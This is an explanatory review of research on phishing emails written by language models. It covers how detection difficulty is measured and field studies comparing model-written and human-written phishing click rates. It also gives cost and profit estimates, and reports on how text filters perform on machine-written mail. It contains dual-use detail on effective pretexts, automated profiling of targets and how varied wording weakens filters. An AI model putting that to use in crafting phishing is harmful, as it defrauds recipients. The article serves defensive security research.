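# Phishing Written by Language Models: How Hard It Is to Detect and Whether Machines Can Grade It

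## What does it mean for a phishing message to be hard to detect?

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages, mostly emails, to make people click a link, open an attachment, pay money or disclose information for an attacker's benefit. It is a form of social engineering, which *User Context* (Greene, Steves and colleagues, 2018) defines as the use of deception to manipulate people for fraud. It targets a person's judgement rather than a flaw in the software. The attacker therefore needs a pretext, an invented story that gives the recipient a reason to believe the message, such as an unpaid invoice, a waiting parcel or a director's request that every manager read a new rule. According to *How Good Are We at Detecting a Phishing Attack*, the success of recent attacks depends on how convincing, and often how familiar, that story is.

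In bulk phishing, an attacker sends one message to thousands of people, hoping that a few will respond. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to a particular person or small group. The distinction is not sharp. Dawkins and Jacobs (2023) write in the *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that any email whose story strongly matches its recipients' work comes close to spear phishing.

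A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to write fluently on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. These models make phishing easier because they can write a clean message tailored to its recipient in seconds. Before, an attacker had to write each message by hand or send everybody the same clumsy text.

### People and filters

To do harm, a phishing email has to get past two detectors, a software filter and the person who reads it. The filter classifies the message as phishing or not based on features such as the sender's address, links, attachments and wording. If the message gets through, the person may or may not recognise it as phishing. Filters do not stop everything, so people are often an organisation's last line of defence, as Dawkins and Jacobs put it.

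A message can get past a software filter but not a human reader, or the other way round. In 2016 NIST sent some of its own staff a fake unpaid invoice with a zip file attached, imitating emails that were then spreading the Locky ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). A fifth of the recipients opened the attachment, although a filter that blocks zip attachments would stop such an email however well the attacker had written it. In contrast, a rambling letter from a stranger could have no link or attachment and come from an address with no record of abuse. Software may find nothing in it to catch, but it would fool hardly anyone who read it.

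Studies of how people respond to phishing usually bypass email filters. For the exercises that Greene and colleagues analysed, a security officer arranged with the IT security team to let the test emails through NIST's firewalls and filters. The results therefore measure how people treat a message that has already arrived, but not whether a real attacker's email would have reached them.

Filtering may still affect how well people detect phishing. As filters improve, people see fewer phishing emails, and *A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019) cites work suggesting that this lack of practice leaves them more vulnerable to those that get through. It also cites experiments unrelated to phishing in which people widened their idea of a threat as threats became rarer. When the paper was written, it was an open question which effect was stronger for email.

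Both detectors can produce false negatives, where they accept a phishing message as genuine, and false positives, where they treat a genuine message as phishing. Either kind of error is easy to avoid by making enough of the other. An employee who deletes every email from outside the building will never fall for an outside phish, but will also lose genuine messages such as suppliers' invoices. Most workplace exercises send only simulated phishing, so they cannot measure false positives. NIST's invoice exercise came close to recording some by accident, when three people who had just fallen for the test phoned the researchers to check that the follow-up survey was not another phish.

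### Behaviour, judgement and scoring

Researchers measure how hard a phishing message is for people to detect by watching what recipients do, asking people what they think of the message, or having a rater score it against a fixed scheme.

The most common way to measure how hard a phishing message is to detect is to observe how people respond to it. An organisation sends its staff a simulated phishing email without warning, then calculates the click rate, which is the share of recipients who click the link or open the attachment, and the reporting rate, which is the share who report the message as suspicious. The advantage of both measures is realism, since recipients are at their own desks, with their own workload, and do not know that the email is a test. A laboratory cannot reproduce this because once people walk into one, "they know" they are being tested, as the researcher Michelle Steves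 says in NIST's 2020 news release *The Phish Scale*.

Click and report counts don't record why people acted as they did. A person who did not click may have spotted the deception, found the subject dull, or never opened the email. A report is better evidence of suspicion, but many people who recognise a phish presumably just delete it. The measured failure rate also depends on which action the organisation counts. In one NIST exercise, 5,024 staff received a fake alert about compromised security tokens. Of these, 439 (8.7%) clicked, but only 107 (2.1%) entered anything on the false login page. The lower figure is more relevant to password theft, while the click rate matters more when the concern is links that install malware.

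The alternative is a judgement study, in which participants sort messages into phishing and genuine, or rate how convincing or suspicious each one seems. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* describes a typical design, with twenty phishing emails and twenty genuine ones shown in random order. Because half the emails are genuine, the researchers can count false positives and distinguish participants who are good at spotting phishing from those who distrust everything. But the task is artificial, because participants know they are looking for deception, they have time to look, and rejecting a genuine email has no real consequences for them, such as an unpaid invoice.

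After each of three workplace phishing exercises in 2016, Greene and colleagues asked people why they had or hadn't clicked. This gave them reasons for real decisions, but only a few from people who had clicked, since there were 29 of them and 22 replied.

With a scoring scale, a rater uses a checklist to grade a message before anyone receives it. Steves and colleagues proposed NIST's Phish Scale for this purpose, because a click rate is available only after the exercise is over. The scale combines a count of cues (observable properties such as a misspelling or a sender's name that does not match the address) with premise alignment, a rating of how closely the story fits the audience's work. The rater is therefore predicting how people will respond without observing any recipients. The cue counts in the 2019 paper came from what Steves and colleagues describe as extremely careful scrutiny,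 and they note that most email users will not notice all the cues found this way. That version also did not give obvious cues more weight than faint ones.

Judgements and scores both raise the question of whether a second rater would have given the same answer. The raw percentage of agreement flatters the raters, since two people who assigned labels at random would sometimes agree too. Kappa corrects for this:

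kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Suppose two raters sort 100 emails into hard and easy, each calls 80 of them hard, and they agree on 84. Random labels in the same proportions would agree on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2, times 100). Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, well below the raw agreement of 0.84.

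*Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* reports a kappa of 0.746, which it describes as high, for sorting 95 simulated campaigns into office-related, personal and IT-related emails. If the raters used the three labels about as often as the final tally suggests, they would have agreed on about 35% of the campaigns by chance and actually agreed on about 83%. But sorting emails by topic is fairly easy, and grading their difficulty is harder. Kappa also measures only agreement, so two raters can agree perfectly that an email is easy to spot and both be wrong about whether the staff who receive it will spot it.

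### Why a click rate cannot stand alone

The Phish Scale grew out of a practical problem with phishing training. Organisations train their staff, send test emails, and expect the click rate to fall. Often it fluctuates instead, and the security chief has to explain the changes to whoever pays for the training. *The NIST Phish Scale*, a slide presentation by Dawkins and Jacobs for people who run such programmes, illustrates the problem with a slide showing ten click rates between 3.2% and 49.3%. The rates are unlabelled, so a viewer might think they compare ten organisations, or staff before and after training.

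All ten rates come from exercises on NIST's own staff, each with a different email. Steves and colleagues describe seven of the emails. Belding (2021), in *The Phish Scale*, lists all ten and gives the rate for an eighth, a message about a scanned file. That leaves the emails about a gift certificate and an Adobe update to match with the two lowest rates. Wherever Belding's list can be checked, it runs from the highest rate to the lowest, so we can infer that the last two rows below are probably in the right order.

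| Story in the email | Recipients | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rule from the director's supposed Gmail account | One unit, about 70 people | 49.3% |
| Warning about visits to restricted websites | One unit, about 70 people | 43.8% |
| Unpaid invoice | One unit, 73 people | 20.5% |
| Scanned file | 62 people | 19.4% |
| New voicemail | One unit, 69 people | 11.6% |
| Valentine's e-card | All staff, about 5,000 | 11.0% |
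| Order confirmation | One unit, 66 people | 9.1% |
| Compromised security token | All staff, about 5,000 | 8.7% |
| Gift certificate | – | 4.8% |
| Adobe update | – | 3.2% |

The top figure should be read only as "about half", because the count that Steves and colleagues print beside it, 39 of 73, works out to 53%.

Five of these emails went to the same unit, which handles finance and administrative support. The click rate was about five times higher for the safety notice than for the order confirmation, a difference that a change in the staff's gullibility alone does not explain. Greene and colleagues also report a longer series of twelve exercises in a single unit of about 70 people, run from 2012 to 2015 under one security officer and with one commercial training system. Click rates ranged from 1.6% to 49.3%, with a median of 11.9%. Rates fell on average over those years but varied so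 much that the researchers could not characterise the effect of the training from click rates alone.

Some of that variation is noise. Eight clicks from 69 people is a rate of 11.6%, but with so few recipients, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 21%. The gap between the voicemail and the order confirmation may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between either of them and the safety notice is far too large to be.

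Click rates also tend to fall when phishing exercises are repeated. Three of the twelve exercises used an identical parcel-delivery email, and its click rate went from 28.6% to 12.2% to 7.7%. The staff may have become better at spotting phishing, or they may have remembered the email. The data can't show which, because the researchers did not track individuals, to protect employees' privacy. The health care study, which covered nearly three million emails at six institutions, shows a similar decline. The median click rate was 25.1% for an institution's first five campaigns and 13.4% for those after its tenth. The median also differed between office-related messages (12.2%) and IT-related ones (18.6%).

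So a low click rate is not necessarily a good sign. According to NIST, the email may have been too easy to detect, been irrelevant to its recipients, or resembled an earlier test. Similarly, Sutter et al. (2022) argue that it is misleading to rank two groups by their clicks if one gets an email about a service that none of its members has heard of and the other gets individually written messages that fit their daily routines.

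Even people who run phishing exercises for a living don't agree on what click rate is normal. In *How to Scale a Phish* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023), training managers each graded one of their own test emails with the Phish Scale and then looked at its click rate. Two managers graded their emails "very difficult", and each had sent theirs to at least 10,000 people. One got a click rate of 3.40% and thought it did not fit the grade, while the other got 7.43% and thought it did.

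The NIST surveys come closest to explaining the spread. The unit that received the fake invoice pays real ones, and a genuine unpaid invoice had recently caused trouble there. People who opened the attachment wrote that they feared they had missed a payment, and the sender's apparent NIST address reassured several of them. People who left it alone noticed the same address, but many of them had nothing to do with invoices, wondered why a colleague was sending them one, and looked the sender up in the staff directory, where no such person was listed. Everyone received the same email, but it was much harder to recognise as phishing for people whose jobs made an invoice plausible.

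A difficulty grade therefore always refers to an audience. In their slides, Dawkins and Jacobs grade one email as least to moderately difficult for NIST as a whole, where the story is relevant to few people's work. They grade the same email as very difficult for the one group of jobs that the story fits.

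## How often do people fall for messages written by language models?

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of GPT-4, in which 112 volunteers were sent simulated phishing emails. Ordinary phishing emails had a click rate of 19–28%, and emails written by GPT-4 had one of 30–44%. The rate was 69–79% for emails that people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a deceptive email credible and relevant, and 43–81% for emails that combined GPT-4 with those rules. In 2023, then, people with a good method still wrote much more effective phishing emails than the model did on its own.

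In later experiments, the click rate for model-written phishing ranged from about 4% to 56%. Most of that variation seems to come from who received the email and what it was about, and little from whether a person or a model wrote it.

### An experiment with volunteers

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues ran a second experiment in 2024 with newer models, described in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026). They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. The volunteers stated their university and field of work when they signed up. The researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails, but did not mention phishing or say they would track clicks. They then randomly assigned each volunteer to one of four groups.

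The control group got a spam message about a research workshop. The researchers had toned it down because email providers kept blocking such messages. Everyone in the expert group got the same invitation to apply for interdisciplinary research projects, which the researchers wrote themselves, following the V-Triad. For the automated group, GPT-4o searched the web for public information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the resulting profile to write an individual email. The last group's emails came from the same system, but two of the researchers could correct the profile or the text before sending.

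| Email | Recipients | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| Human experts | 24 | 13 | 54% |
| Fully automated | 26 | 14 | 54% |
| Automated with human help | 25 | 14 | 56% |

The paper gives percentages for the groups, and the counts above are the whole numbers that fit them and add up to 101. (Elsewhere in the paper the sizes of the last two groups are the other way round, which makes no practical difference.)

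Of the 26 people who received fully automated emails, 14 clicked, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 71% for the click rate. The interval for the control email is 4% to 29%, so the automated emails clearly did better than ordinary spam. The comparison with human experts is much less precise. The data are consistent with a true advantage of about 25 percentage points for either side, so "on par" means only that a small experiment found no difference.

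The experts' 54% also includes 11 emails, out of 24, in which the link mistakenly covered the whole remainder of the text instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended. Heiding and colleagues note that the difference may be due to chance, which is fair with such small numbers. Still, without the mistake, the experts might well have had a lower click rate than the automated system.

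Some volunteers may never have seen their email. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), a preprint about the same experiment, only 60 of the 101 showed any activity after signing up. The click rate among people who read the email could therefore be higher than 54%. Dividing the clicks by 60 would be the wrong correction, because clicking was itself one of the two things that counted as activity (the other was claiming the gift card within a week).

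Afterwards the researchers asked the volunteers what had made them trust or distrust the email. About 40% of the answers from the two groups that received automated emails mentioned the personal content as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender, because the researchers had to send from unfamiliar domains.

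### A whole university's staff

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (USENIX Security Symposium, August 2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran an exercise on 7,741 ordinary employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, rather than on volunteers. The researchers started with only email addresses. A web search found public information linked to 4,010 of the addresses and none for the other 3,731.

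The researchers sent 3,310 of the people with public information an email personalised by small open language models (Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters) running on their own hardware. The models condensed the first few search results into a profile, picked a suitable sender from a list of invented ones and wrote an email to match, typically a conference invitation or a proposal to collaborate. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote emails by hand to another 100 people, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, either a password-reset message adapted from the university's earlier exercises or a staff survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

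The paper's main click rates are 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails that the models personalised and 24.2% for emails that the human personalised. The 10.0% is a share of all emails sent (330 clicks out of 3,310), while the other two rates count only delivered emails. Among delivered emails, the models' rate is 10.4% (330 of 3,177). The human's rate comes from only 99 delivered emails, with 24 clicks, but even the low end of its 95% interval (about 17% to 34%) is above the models' rate.

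Czybik and colleagues also write that personalisation makes the click rate 2.74 times higher. You get that figure only if you combine the human's emails with the models' (354 clicks from 3,276 emails, or 10.8%) and divide by the generic rate (144 from 3,653, or 3.9%). For the models alone, the rate is 10.0%, about 2.6 times the generic rate.

Even 2.6 is probably too high, because the two groups differed in more than the type of email they received. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, but most of those who got a generic email did not. Emails to addresses without public information also bounced more often, which suggests that more of those accounts were out of use. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly selected people with public information, which allows a fairer comparison.

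| Email and recipients | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by the human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by the models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, to people with public information | 547 | 32 | 5.9% |
| Generic, to people without public information | 3,106 | 112 | 3.6% |

Among people with public information, the models' personalisation raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%, a factor of about 1.8 (95% interval roughly 1.2 to 2.5). The effect is clear but smaller than the one reported in the abstract.

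It is also unclear how much of the gain at Braunschweig came from the personal details. The generic emails were about a password and a survey, while the personalised ones were mostly about academic opportunities. Click rates in NIST's exercises varied greatly with the story even without personalisation, so some of the gain may come from a more attractive subject. A generic conference invitation would have been a useful control.

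The researchers divided the recipients into thirds by the length of the profiles that the models had produced. The click rate for personalised emails was 12.7% in the third with the shortest profiles, 12.1% in the middle third and 6.3% in the third with the longest. Generic emails had a click rate of 5.5% in that last group, so personalisation made almost no difference for the people with the longest profiles. Only ten people in that group clicked a generic email, however, so the comparison is rough.

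Czybik and colleagues think the models paraphrased long profiles instead of using concrete details from them. They measured the share of each profile's words that reappeared in the email and got a median of 0.17 for the longest profiles and 0.18 for the others. That difference seems too small to halve the click rate. People with long profiles may also have clicked less because they receive many genuine conference invitations and have learned to ignore them.

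### Field studies with the same text for everyone

Other workplace studies compared authors without personalising each email. For *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024), the security team of a large public university in the United States sent simulated phishing emails to 9,129 employees. Lateral phishing comes from inside the organisation, usually from a colleague's hijacked account, so the test emails showed an internal sender. They also bypassed the university's filters.

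GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote one email for each of three stories. In the first, a supervisor asks for information about professional development. In the second, the university takes reservations for glasses for an upcoming solar eclipse. In the third, an unknown colleague offers a remote job. Each of the six emails went to about 1,500 people, and the researchers recorded whether people clicked the link and whether they typed anything into the page it opened.

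| Story | Clicked, human author | Clicked, GPT-4 | Entered data, human author | Entered data, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Eclipse glasses | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

Only the eclipse email's two versions differed in clicks or data entry by more than chance would likely explain. Even there, the study compared one text by GPT-4 with one text by one person, and a second attempt by either might have reversed the order. The story made a much bigger difference than the author. The supervisor's email got more than four times as many clicks as the job offer, regardless of who wrote them.

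About 44% of the people who clicked then entered data, and this share was the same for both authors. It was 52% for GPT-4's supervisor email but only 19% for its job offer, so clicks on some emails are worth more to an attacker than clicks on others. The researchers sent a questionnaire to all 463 people who had entered data, and 34 completed it. Of the four influences on trust they were asked about, respondents rated the internal address strongest (4.77 out of 5) and urgency weakest (3.43). The group is small and self-selected, but its answers fit the results in the table.

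The largest of these studies, by Weinz and colleagues (2025), covered 36,699 people in organisations of different sizes, according to a summary by Czybik and colleagues. Click rates sometimes exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and the model-written emails sometimes did better than traditional phishing. Czybik and colleagues also list a 2025 master's thesis by Nathan Sniegowski, with 23,743 participants, which found that emails from specially trained models often looked more credible because they were polished and relevant. Neither study personalised emails for individuals, so both are evidence about how well models write rather than about automated spear phishing.

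### Why one experiment found 54% and another 10%

Even when the email contained nothing personal, about 12% of the volunteers clicked, against 3.9% of the Braunschweig staff, a threefold difference. For emails that models had personalised, the difference was about fivefold, 54% against 10%. On these numbers, most of that gap has little to do with the models. The calculation is rough, because the 12% comes from three clicks and the two groups received different generic emails, but it suggests looking first at differences between the recipients.

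The volunteers had signed up for a study, were hoping for a gift card and expected emails based on what they had told the researchers. They did not know that the emails were phishing, but they had a reason to open one that mentioned their field. The Braunschweig staff, by contrast, were told by the university a week before the first email that a phishing exercise was coming. The university also gave them training material and asked them to delete anything suspicious. Many had been through similar exercises in 2024.

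The volunteers' emails were also based on better information. Each volunteer had stated a university and a field, so the search tool could easily find the right person, and the researchers judged 88% of the profiles correct and sufficient. At Braunschweig the models had only an email address, and they sometimes mixed up details about people with similar names. The volunteers were also mostly students and researchers, for whom an invitation to join a research project is highly relevant. One wrote afterwards that they were applying for similar programmes at the time. The Braunschweig emails went to administrators and technicians as well.

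Differences in how the emails were delivered do not help to explain the gap. The Braunschweig researchers arranged for the university's spam filter to let their emails through, whereas the volunteers' emails had to pass ordinary commercial filters. If anything, this should have made the Braunschweig click rate higher.

Both figures can be right for their own setting. The Braunschweig rate is the better starting point for assessing the risk to a workplace, because employees don't volunteer to be phished or fill in a questionnaire for the attacker first. Czybik and colleagues regard their 10% as a lower bound, since they used small models and had to warn everyone. The warning probably reduced clicks, as people without one clicked more in an earlier field experiment they cite. But the study's emails were exempt from the filter, unlike a criminal's, so the rate for real attacks could be below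 10%.

### Whether models have caught up with human experts

Heiding's team found that models did as well as human experts, while the Braunschweig team found that a human did more than twice as well as the models. The human's task differed between the two studies. In Heiding's experiment with volunteers, the experts wrote one email for the whole group, while the models wrote to each person individually. The models may have been less persuasive and made up for it with personal detail, or the other way round, and we can't tell which from the experiment. At Braunschweig the models no longer had the advantage of being the only ones to personalise, because the human also tailored every email, using the same kind of public information and the same invented senders.

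The studies also used different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were among the best available in 2024. The Braunschweig researchers chose models small enough to run on a single graphics card because an attacker might avoid commercial services that could notice the abuse. In a small trial with consenting participants, ChatGPT wrote clearly better profiles than the local models. The researchers did not measure clicks in that trial, so it is unknown how much a stronger model would have narrowed the gap in clicks between the local models and the human.

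Parity is least surprising in the study by Bethany and colleagues, because before sending any emails the researchers adjusted the professional's to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation. The emails then differed in little except wording. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could already phrase a workplace email as effectively as a professional. It is weaker evidence that a model can choose the story as well as a person can, because the researchers chose all three stories.

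The rates in the two experiments by Heiding's team can't be compared directly, because the 2023 emails offered a gift card for a coffee shop and the 2024 emails a research project. The models' rate rose from 30–44% to 54%, but the human experts' rate fell from 69–79% to 54%, and the experts presumably didn't get worse at phishing in a year. The results therefore don't establish that models caught up with experts between 2023 and 2024.

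As of late 2026, all the models in these experiments are generations old, even those in papers dated 2026. Newer models are better at searching the web and at long tasks, which very likely helps them profile people. The human result at Braunschweig shows that the models could have done better with the same public information. Czybik and colleagues treat that result as an upper bound for more advanced models, but it came from one researcher who spent seven minutes on each email, and a model can work for longer.

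More recent work does not fill the gap. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) varied the amount of workplace detail in model-written messages, but it measured intentions instead of clicks, by asking participants who knew the messages were simulated what they would do. All the click experiments also concern a single email, so they provide little evidence about telephone or chat scams, which depend on keeping a conversation going. Heiding and colleagues list voice and social media as subjects for future work.

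### What a message costs and what it might earn

The experiments agree better on cost. In the Braunschweig experiment, searching, profiling and writing cost about $120 for 4,010 emails, or $0.03 each, assuming a graphics processor rented at $2 an hour. Each email took about 45 seconds, compared with seven minutes for the human. Heiding and colleagues paid about $0.04 per email for commercial models. Doing the same work by hand for four targets took them 34 minutes per target, including 23 minutes of research.

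The human's higher click rate does not make up for the extra time. At the average American wage that Heiding's team uses, $34.55 an hour, seven minutes of work per email costs about $4. With 24 clicks per 100 emails at Braunschweig, each click would cost about $17, compared with about $0.30 for the models' emails. At the team's figure for the global average wage, $2.25 an hour, each click on the human's emails would still cost about $1.10.

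Most criminals, however, are choosing between personalised mail and a generic template that costs almost nothing to reuse. By the fairer comparison at Braunschweig, personalising 100 emails costs about $3 and brings in 4.5 additional clicks, or about $0.67 per additional click. Personalising is profitable only if each additional click earns the criminal more than that on average.

Heiding and colleagues try to answer this with a simple formula:

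profit per email = (payoff × click rate × conversion rate) − (hourly wage × hours spent) − fixed cost

The payoff is the average amount an attacker gets from a successful phish, which they set at $136 based on an industry estimate. The conversion rate is the probability that a click leads to any money. There is no reliable data on this rate for phishing, so they borrow low, medium and high values of 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9% from legitimate marketing. The wage is what the attacker could have earned in an honest job.

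With the medium conversion rate, a fully automated email earns $136 × 0.538 × 0.0235, or $1.72 on average. Subtracting $0.05 for computing and sending leaves $1.67. The researchers assume each email takes one minute of the attacker's time, so an hour's work brings in about $100, or $98 after deducting the global average wage. An expert's email earns about the same per recipient, but the researchers assume it takes 30 minutes, so the profit falls to $1.20 an hour. They conclude from such calculations that automation can make large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

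The 30-minute figure is questionable because in the experiment the experts wrote one email and sent it to the whole group. Half an hour spread over 24 recipients is 75 seconds each, which raises the profit from $1.20 to about $80 an hour, not far below the automated system's $98. Heiding and colleagues would reply that a single email works only for a small group of similar people, and that the experts would have to keep writing new ones for thousands of varied targets. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

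Profit also depends on the click rate. If the click rate were the 10% from Braunschweig instead of 54%, with everything else unchanged, the profit at the global average wage would drop from $98 to about $14 an hour, and someone who could earn the American average would lose money. The researchers also estimate that building the tool takes 260 hours and costs $16,120. With the medium conversion rate, an attacker would recover that cost after 9,878 emails at the 54% click rate, but only after about 69,000 at 10%. The researchers acknowledge that they left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which makes all these profits too high.

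Automated spear phishing is still profitable under most of the assumptions above for an attacker with low living costs and a long list of targets. But the 50-fold figure isn't a reliable forecast, because it depends on a high click rate among volunteers, a conversion rate taken from marketing, and a comparison with very expensive human labor.

### What criminals actually send

A reader commenting on *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, an online summary by Heiding's team, was confused about not having heard of scammers making full use of such a cheap method. The reply was that it was just a matter of time before they did.

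At the end of 2026, the companies that watch for such attacks give a mixed picture. Proofpoint sells email security and sees a large volume of malicious mail. Its 4 December post, *2026: The Year of AI Slop* (2026), contrasts warnings that AI makes attackers better at social engineering with a reality it calls "much sloppier". *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports similar comments that Proofpoint researcher Selena Larson made three weeks earlier. She sees attackers making many mistakes because they rely on AI, and little evidence that they have become more sophisticated.

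In October, Proofpoint instead emphasised AI-written phishing that avoids the familiar warning signs, and described its own approach to detecting it, as covered in The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026). Because Proofpoint sells detection software, it has an interest in describing attacks as hard to detect and less to gain from calling them sloppy, so the December assessment deserves more weight.

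The two accounts are compatible if most attackers use AI carelessly and a few use it well. Careless use is also easier to detect. An analyst can recognise a careless AI-written email by its mistakes, such as leftover chatbot text, but a good one looks like any other well-written email and may never be counted. When Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate which emails a machine had written, it did better on those from the older GPT-3.5 than on those from newer models. It is therefore safer to say that much of the AI use we can identify is sloppy than to say this of AI use in general.

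Figures on the amount of phishing do not show how often people fall for messages written by language models. *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Proofpoint's phishing detections rose to 4.5 times the previous year's level in Europe and 1.5 times worldwide. Detections can rise because attackers send more emails, the software catches more or the company gains customers, and they do not show whether people or language models wrote the emails. Official statistics do not show this either. The FBI's complaint centre received about 115,000 reports of phishing in 2019 and about 300,000 in 2023, according to Heiding and colleagues, but ChatGPT only appeared in November 2022, near the end of that period. Bethany and colleagues suggest that language models may be to blame for a 15% rise in phishing incidents between 2022 and 2023 at the university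 they studied, but they give no evidence about the emails themselves.

A simpler reason for the slow adoption is that crude phishing still works. Bethany and colleagues describe an earlier analysis, by Ho and colleagues, of 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organisations. Most attackers who had taken over an employee's account used generic text, although they could have read the victim's correspondence and tailored their messages to it. They still succeeded often enough that such attackers have little reason to spend months building a profiling tool.

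Attackers who want to get into a particular organisation have more reason to personalise. Czybik and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Barracuda, another email security vendor, that spear phishing made up only 0.1% of phishing emails but led to 66% of breaches. If that is roughly right, an increase in skilled, automated spear phishing could do a lot of damage even if most phishing emails remained sloppy.

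## Do machine-written messages get past filters and AI email assistants?

Most of the click experiments bypassed email filters, but the one with volunteers did not. Of the 51 people who were sent a model-written email, 28 clicked, so at least 28 emails reached a reader. The links were harmless, though, so filters had less to detect than in a real attack.

### What a filter can check

A mail system can check who sent a message, where its links lead, what is known about the sender's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign), and how the message is worded.

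Two common standards, SPF and DKIM, help show that a message comes from the domain it names. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can verify. Neither standard shows that the domain's owner is honest. The system can also check links by looking up their addresses in lists of known malicious sites or by opening the pages in an isolated environment, called a sandbox. It can also consider the domain's reputation, including its age and earlier complaints about it.

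Better wording doesn't change other signs of phishing, such as a new domain or a false login page. But filters also look for resemblance to messages that people have already reported. This resemblance was often why email programs blocked the spam that Heiding and colleagues first tried as their control email. A language model can write a different text for every recipient, so filters have no earlier copy to match.

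A thousand differently worded emails may still lead to the same false page, and a filter can block that page's address. Heiding and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that varied wording makes signature detection (matching against known malicious content) obsolete. Their own cost estimate includes about a cent per email for new domains, because filters block domains that send too many emails.

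A detector's performance on text alone is therefore weak evidence of how a full mail system would perform. The system might block a perfectly worded email because of its link, or let through a suspiciously worded one because it comes from a colleague's hijacked account and passes every check on the sender.

### Detectors that read the text

The broadest comparison of text detectors comes from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge". They ran five detectors from academic research and five from industry on public collections of human-written and model-written email, without retraining any of them. Their main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines both kinds of error in one number:

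MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of phishing emails the detector flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of genuine emails it passes, and FP is the number it flags by mistake. An MCC of 1 means no errors, 0 means no better than chance, and −1 means every answer is wrong.

Nine of the ten detectors had a lower MCC on the model-written collections. These five show the range:

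| Detector | MCC, human-written | MCC, model-written |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| ScamLLM | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Rspamd | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Email Agent | 0.22 | 0.27 |

If half the emails in a test were phishing and SecureNet were wrong equally often about phishing and genuine emails, its fall from 0.78 to 0.53 would mean that its error rate rose from 11% to 24%. Under the same assumptions, Email Agent, the only detector that did better on model-written email, would still be wrong 36% of the time, down from 39%. Several other detectors were close to chance even on human-written email, so they had little room to get worse.

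SpamAssassin and Rspamd are also at a disadvantage in this benchmark because these working mail filters normally use information about the sender and links as well as the text. Chen and colleagues list the lack of such signals as a limitation.

The decline can't all be attributed to machine authorship, because the human-written and model-written emails come from different collections, which may differ in topic, age and labelling. Chen and colleagues say their comparison does not separate the effect of authorship from these differences. The share of emails that are phishing also affects the MCC. A detector that catches 90% of phishing and wrongly flags 10% of genuine email has an MCC of 0.80 if half the emails are phishing, but only 0.62 if a tenth are.

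Two further comparisons avoid most of this problem. In one, researchers automatically rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways. SecureNet's MCC was 0.74 on one set of rewrites and 0.46 on another. In the other, they used the same prompts and procedure but had different language models write the emails. SecureNet's MCC was 0.64 for emails by a Llama model and 0.20 for emails by a DeepSeek model. How a model words a message clearly affects detection, but a result for one model doesn't carry over to another.

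The results on the DeepSeek emails also show that a single score can hide large differences between detectors. SecureNet caught 7.4% of these emails and XGBoost, a detector based on writing style, caught 87.8%, yet both had an MCC of 0.20. With equal numbers of phishing and genuine emails, those figures would fit a SecureNet that raises almost no false alarms and an XGBoost that flags about 70% of genuine emails. Neither is much use, because SecureNet misses most of the phishing and XGBoost would raise too many false alarms.

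### Why persuasion becomes a weaker signal

Chen and colleagues tested whether phishing stands out by how hard it tries to persuade. They considered six principles of persuasion (authority, liking, reciprocity, social proof, scarcity and commitment) and used an existing model to score emails on all 21 pairings, including each principle with itself.

In human-written email, phishing scored higher than genuine email on every pair, but the differences were modest, with effect sizes from 0.11 to 0.30. An effect of 0.30 means that a randomly chosen phishing email scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. In model-written email, phishing scored significantly higher on only two pairs, with effects below 0.04, which is barely better than chance. Seven pairs showed no significant difference, and genuine email scored slightly higher on the remaining twelve.

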